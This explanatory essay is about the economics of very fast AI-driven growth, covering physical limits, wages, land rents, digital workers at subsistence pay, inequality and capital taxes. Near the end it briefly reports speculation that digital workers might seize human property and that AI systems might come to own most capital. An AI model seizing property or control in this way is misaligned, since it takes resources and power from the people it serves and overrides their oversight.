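Further growth would require reaching other stars, and nothing can travel faster than light. If a civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed, its distance from home is proportional to the time *t* since it set out, so the volume it can reach is proportional to *t*³. That volume grows at a rate of 3/*t*, which falls as *t* increases.

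| Years since expansion began | Growth rate of reachable volume | Time until the volume doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| 100 | 3% a year | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% a year | 260 years |
| 100,000 | 0.003% a year | 26,000 years |

The volume added each year increases without limit, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The first row overstates growth, because the nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light-years away and matter between the stars is extremely thin. Growth would later be slower than the table implies, because the galaxy is a flat disc. Once the sphere is much wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within reach grows with *t*² and the rate is about 2/*t*.

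Ord puts the number of stars in the galaxy at 200 billion, which is one star doubled about 37 times. If an economy already made full use of its own star and kept doubling every year, it would need all the others in about 37 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Rapid growth in physical resources would therefore have to end soon after an economy had made full use of its own star.

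### Can value grow without matter?

Even today's growth rate would eventually make the economy impossibly large. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calculates that after 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach this size within 250 years. If it doubled every month, it would do so within 20 years.

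Hanson made a similar calculation in 2009, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. If output keeps doubling every 15 years, it multiplies by 10^200 in 10,000 years. Slower growth only postpones the problem. In a later book, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson considers growth by a factor of 10^3000 over a million years, which requires a growth rate of only about 0.7% a year.

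The usual reply is that GDP measures what people pay for goods and services, not the quantity of matter in them, and people may pay more for a better arrangement of the same atoms. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets a play on one stage entertain far more people. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly disputed Hanson's argument, denying that the number of atoms limits how satisfied people can be. A reader of Econlib (2009) pointed out that, on that view, Caplan should give up his life for a drug that gave him infinite pleasure for a millisecond.

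Karnofsky develops this objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He accepts that a single experience could in principle be worth 10^71 times as much as everything the world now produces in a year. But someone who valued it that highly and didn't mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took the gamble, they would probably all lose.

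Karnofsky then imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a perfect year, in which each second is worth as much as the world's present annual output. At 2% growth, the economy would exceed even that total in roughly 9,000 years. Hanson (2009) applies a similar test to virtual reality in *Limits to growth*, and doubts that any simulated life could be good enough to justify such gambles.

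These arguments don't prove that value has a limit, as Karnofsky concedes, but they make endless exponential growth in value very hard to believe. Sandberg and Manheim go further in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), arguing that the speed of light restricts economic growth and that the physics of information sets a much higher but finite limit on value in a broader sense.

The reply is more convincing over decades or centuries, when better designs and services could raise output greatly without more materials. How far this can go depends partly on whether scarce physical goods such as food, housing and power become weak links that hold back growth in total output.

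Karnofsky concludes that the world should be ready for stagnation, explosion or collapse, because growth of a few per cent a year can't continue for long by historical standards. His calculation, which uses a limit of one present-day world economy per atom, supports the claim that present growth must eventually end. But it gives no reason to expect the end soon, since the economy would still be far below that limit after several more centuries of 2% growth.

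### Overshoot and collapse

Output could also fall. Karnofsky lists climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI as the most serious dangers, and considers natural disasters such as asteroid strikes much less likely to end growth for good. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a civilisation that keeps using more energy could collapse, grow more slowly or expand into space.

A limit produces a smooth plateau only if growth slows soon enough. Suppose an economy takes two years to respond after it passes a safe limit. It would overshoot by about 5% if it doubles every 30 years, but would reach four times the limit if it doubles every year. Waste heat could cause such an overshoot because the deep ocean takes centuries or longer to warm fully. A very fast-growing economy might release a dangerous amount of heat before most of the warming appeared.

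*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, made overshoot famous. *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024) describes the report's business-as-usual scenario, in which scarce resources or pollution cause the world economy to collapse around 2030, and defends it as a consequence of the laws of thermodynamics. Critics cited by Abbot and Malani argue that the report ignored improvements in productivity. The critics have the better case on timing, because thermodynamics sets limits but doesn't determine when an economy will reach them, and other forecasts from that period, which predicted mass famine before 2000, proved wrong. But the failure of those forecasts is less reassuring about an economy that doubles every year, because farmers and engineers would have less time to adapt than they had when doubling took decades.

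Recovery could also be faster in an automated economy. At 2% growth, an economy that lost half its output would take 35 years to regain it. Factories that could double their number every year would need only one year, provided enough suppliers, power stations and technical knowledge survived. If a war destroyed too many of these, the remaining factories could no longer copy themselves, and the economy would recover much more slowly, or perhaps never.

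## What would the economy look like once growth had settled?

Fast growth can't continue forever, but it could settle in several ways. Output might keep growing at a steady fast rate for a long period, or level off at a high plateau. Digital workers might multiply until their pay barely covers the cost of running them, or machine-made goods might become so cheap that people spend most of their money on services from other people.

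The table compares these outcomes when machines can do nearly all work. The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, and rents are payments for land and natural resources.

| Outcome | Wages | Labour share | Interest rates | Rents | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fast growth | Flat, or rising more slowly than output | Falls towards zero | High | Small share of income | Very high, in favour of machine owners |
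| High plateau | Can fall towards zero | Falls towards zero | Low | Most of income | Depends on who owns land and energy |
| Subsistence | Fall to the cost of running a digital worker | Rises, if digital workers count as labour | High while their numbers grow | Rise if space or energy runs short | Large gap between people with and without capital |
| Human services | Rise | Stays high | Fall as extra machines add less | Highest in places people want to be | Lower, because most people can earn a wage |

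### Machines that make machines

If machines can do all the work and twice as many always make twice as many goods (constant returns), the economy grows at

growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

Here *s* is the savings rate (the share of output that people invest), *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. Take again machines worth $100 that make $50 of goods a year, with 5% wearing out. Growth then depends on saving:

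| Share of output invested | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 30% |

The interest rate is 45% in every row, because a machine earns 50% of its price and loses 5% to wear. Even a fully automated economy does not grow if people consume nine tenths of its output. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each lead to growth of 30% a year.

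As before, growth keeps speeding up if the machines keep improving. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how patient people are, saving wouldn't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that returns could stay high enough to sustain steady growth. His *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) responds to a revival of Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated. Investors want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, and they also have to recover the value their machines lose. If new models make old chips lose 30% of their value a year, machines must earn more than 33% a year, however many already exist. The machines in the example earn enough, but only because the example assumes that returns never fall. Obsolescence would also fade once technology stopped improving, so a shortage of land or energy is the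 more lasting threat to steady growth.

Wages depend on how closely machines can replace people. If the two are interchangeable, wages stay flat while output grows. Suppose workers make $60 of goods, machines make $40, and machine output grows 20% a year. After 20 years workers still earn $60, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 4%. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes, adding machines makes human work more valuable. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, a 100-fold rise in output raises wages tenfold, although workers' share of income still falls to a tenth of what it was.

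Better robots could also lower wages. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, investors can pay either for robots or for tools that people use. As robots improve, investors move money out of tools, so people have less to work with. If a third of the income from the jobs people do goes to the owners of tools, making robots four times as productive halves wages, unless people's own productivity rises.

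*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that wages have a ceiling. If computers can do every job, employers won't pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Human work keeps some value because hiring a person frees computers for other tasks, and Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before full automation. But wages stop rising with output. He cites an estimate that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. If a brain performs 10^18, ten billion people would add only one part in 10^26 to that total.

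### When land or energy runs short

If machines can't make up for a lack of something essential, such as land or sunlight, it eventually limits output, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100% as machines multiply. A simple formula shows how:

1 ÷ output = 1 ÷ (0.5 × machines) + 1 ÷ 1,000

Machines alone could still produce goods worth half their own value each year, but land limits output to 1,000. As before, 5% of machines wear out every year.

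| Value of machines | Output | Landowners' share of income | Return on an extra machine, after wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.9 | 1% | 44% |
| 200 | 91 | 9% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 333 | 33% | 17% |
| 3,000 | 600 | 60% | 3% |

If investors want a return of at least 3% a year for delaying consumption, growth stops at the level shown in the last row. Replacing worn-out machines then takes 150 of the 600 units of output. Landowners receive 360 of the remaining 450, or 80%. Low interest rates also make land expensive. At 3%, land that earns 360 a year is worth 12,000, four times as much as all the machines.

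Suppose a person can do the work of a $100,000 machine. An employer could rent that machine for its return plus wear, so the person earns about $49,000 in the first row and $8,000 in the last. If engineers then make machines ten times as productive, output rises only to about 870, the landowners' share rises to 87%, and the wage falls to $800. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that wages fall towards zero when a resource limits growth and ever-better machines can perfectly replace people.

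This shift in income could take a long time to begin. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, and their share isn't clearly rising.

### Digital workers at subsistence

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers what would happen if people could copy workers as easily as software. His workers are "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave like the originals. An uploaded contract lawyer might agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If lawyers' wages are above that level, investors can lend the copy the price of its hardware and collect repayments from its earnings.

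Copying would continue until wages fell to the lowest level that any capable upload would accept. Even if most uploads refused to be copied, the result would be the same, because copies of one willing lawyer could fill the whole market for legal work. Lenders would also look for the people most willing to work hard for little, so those people's values would soon be the most common.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage in each job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to attract a second competitor. Suppose running a digital lawyer costs $2,000 a year and training one costs $1 million. With a million copies, training adds only $1 per copy, so the wage would settle slightly above $2,000 a year, and human lawyers would have to compete at that price.

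In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once around 1,000 people's brains have been scanned. He still expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, because there would be so many digital workers copied from them. This is partly a matter of accounting, since the same money would count as capital income if companies owned the copies as property.

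Hanson chose one month as the economy's doubling time. Interest rates would be enormous by human standards, but a typical digital worker would think 1,000 times as fast as a person. To that worker, a month would feel like 83 years, and the economy would seem to grow by less than 1% a year.

Wages could collapse even if AI isn't built from brain scans. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI able to replace people is equivalent to a huge increase in the supply of labour. Wages fall if AI workers multiply much faster than the factories and equipment they use, unless better technology compensates. In Hanson's 2001 model of machine intelligence, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. People can still get richer if they keep a constant share of all capital.

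The argument for subsistence wages relies heavily on unrestricted copying. A law that limited copies could keep wages up, but Hanson doubts that governments could enforce one everywhere. He would prefer to tax uploads and compensate those who lose out. Caplan, on Econlib (2016), calls the case for monthly doubling "astoundingly weak" because zoning rules alone could prevent it. But slower growth would only delay the fall in wages if copies still multiplied faster than the equipment they use.

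### Paying for human company

People might still prefer human care, sport and music after full automation. Trammell and Korinek compare the demand for human work with the demand for horses and sailing boats. Engines took over most of their work, but spending on horses and sailing boats hasn't approached zero.

Whether human services come to dominate spending depends on how readily people accept machine-made alternatives. The table assumes that people start by spending half their money on human services and half on machine-made goods, and that machine-made goods then become 1,000 times as plentiful while the amount of human work stays the same.

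| Elasticity of substitution | Human services' share of spending | What an hour of human work buys in machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 1 million times as much |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | 3% | 32 times as much |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.1% | The same as before |

In the first row, people are extremely rich in goods but short of one another's time. Baumol's effect is almost at its limit, and total output as consumers value it has only doubled. Extra machines add very little that people want, so interest rates would fall. In the third row, human services become a tiny part of the economy, but wages still rise greatly.

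Restrepo doubts that a preference for human contact can protect wages forever. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. If enough computing power can make up for the missing human contact, a human therapist can't earn more than that computing power costs. This argument works for medicine and therapy, where patients mainly want a result, but it is much weaker for a football match or a friend's wedding, where a machine could perform better and still not provide the same product.

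Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* is hopeful about demand for human-made content, though it concedes this might be wishful thinking. Popular performers can serve millions of people at once, so wages could be very unequal if people worked mainly in entertainment. Childcare would spread income more widely, because one person can look after only a few children.

### What stays scarce?

These outcomes differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about which essential input, if any, machines can't make more of. If there is no such input, steady fast growth can continue. If the input is land or energy, output reaches a plateau and most income goes to rents. If it is human attention, most income goes to wages.

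Digital workers could earn subsistence pay under either steady growth or a plateau, but only if owners or the workers themselves can make copies freely. Given the physical limits, steady fast growth would probably give way to a plateau. Services provided by humans could still be important at the plateau if people valued them enough.

### Would fortunes freeze?

In most of these outcomes, people's incomes depend on what they own. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000 and expects them to become multimillionaires quickly.

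What households earn from their wealth depends on what they own and when. In the steady-growth example, $100,000 of machines earns $45,000 a year, but at the plateau it earns only $3,000. Many households also have no wealth, or hold much of it in ordinary housing, which does not help make robots or chips. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half.

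Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. If nearly all income came from such assets, the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

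Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as machines accumulated, each one became less profitable and wages rose. Full automation would remove this check on inequality. It would also stop young people from building wealth by saving from their wages, and poor countries from catching up by giving their workers better equipment. New companies could still succeed, but if AI systems ran them, the profits would go to whoever owned the AI.

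Workers could fare better during the transition than after it. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then fall as machines take over those tasks too. That would give workers time to buy capital. In 1994, Hanson similarly suggested that people exchange part of their future wages for a wider range of assets.

People who own assets when growth slows may keep them for a long time. Suppose newcomers receive a tenth of all new wealth each year. If total wealth grows 20% a year, the original owners' share falls to 43% after 50 years. If it grows 2% a year, they still hold 91%, and if it doesn't grow, they hold everything.

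Lower returns also make fortunes diverge more slowly. If one family reinvests 90% of its investment income and another reinvests 80%, the first family's wealth doubles relative to the second's in about 21 years at a return of 45%. At a return of 3%, the doubling takes almost 240 years.

There are several reasons to doubt that ownership would really freeze:

- **Slower growth changes which assets matter.** In the plateau example, landowners' share of income rises from 1% to 60%. Machine owners could protect themselves by buying land early, but some would buy too little or choose the wrong places. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.
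- **Returns might stay unequal.** Large investors can already buy into private companies that small savers can't. If one fortune earns 4% and another 3%, and both owners reinvest everything, the first doubles relative to the second in 72 years, even if the economy as a whole doesn't grow.
- **Small political risks add up.** A 1% yearly chance of a revolution or seizure of property becomes a 63% chance over a century. Caplan makes a more extreme calculation about Hanson's digital workers. If about 100 of their generations pass in a human year, and each has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance is about 40% a year. But he also expects people to copy only docile workers, which would make the danger small.
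- **AI systems might become the owners.** A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would understand these better than human investors do. The human share could then fall close to zero.

The arithmetic supports the claim that ordinary competition would reorder fortunes more slowly once growth slowed. It doesn't show that ownership would be permanent, because it leaves out politics and the shift from machines to land. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to use trusts that restrict spending, to guard against an heir who would spend everything. An heir who lost the family's capital would have no wages to rebuild it with.

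### Taxing capital, land or consumption

Trammell and Patel argue that only a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Redistribution would be easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But owners could move their capital abroad more quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. A country that refused to join the tax could therefore soon outgrow those that joined.

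Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers even if every country joined. If savers require a 3% return after tax, a 50% tax means that machines must return 6% before tax. People therefore build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less.

This is a good objection while machines mostly help workers, but when machines simply replace workers, the effect on wages can reverse. In the plateau example, a 50% tax on the return from machines raises the yearly cost of renting a $100,000 machine from $8,000 to $11,000, so the wage of a person who does the same job also rises to $11,000. Landowners pay instead. Their income falls by 78, while the tax raises only 68, because a quarter fewer machines are left to work the land. A direct tax on land could raise the same amount without reducing output.

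Land taxes are therefore well suited to a plateau, but they can't raise much before one, because a tax can't take more than the land earns and natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. During steady fast growth, governments would have to tax machines or consumption. A capital tax that cut saving from 50% to 40% of output would lower growth from 20% to 15% in the earlier example. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in that kind of economy. It would guarantee everyone an income, but ownership of the machines could still become more and more concentrated.

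Any of these taxes requires a government that the owners don't control. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people can keep some political power even when nobody needs their work, because they could cause enough disruption to demand a say. The same reader replied that the threat of disruption would give governments a reason to watch people more closely, and that AI-run states would have less to fear from human violence. If the reader is right, people would need to secure their share of capital, or their legal claim to its income, while employers still needed their work.
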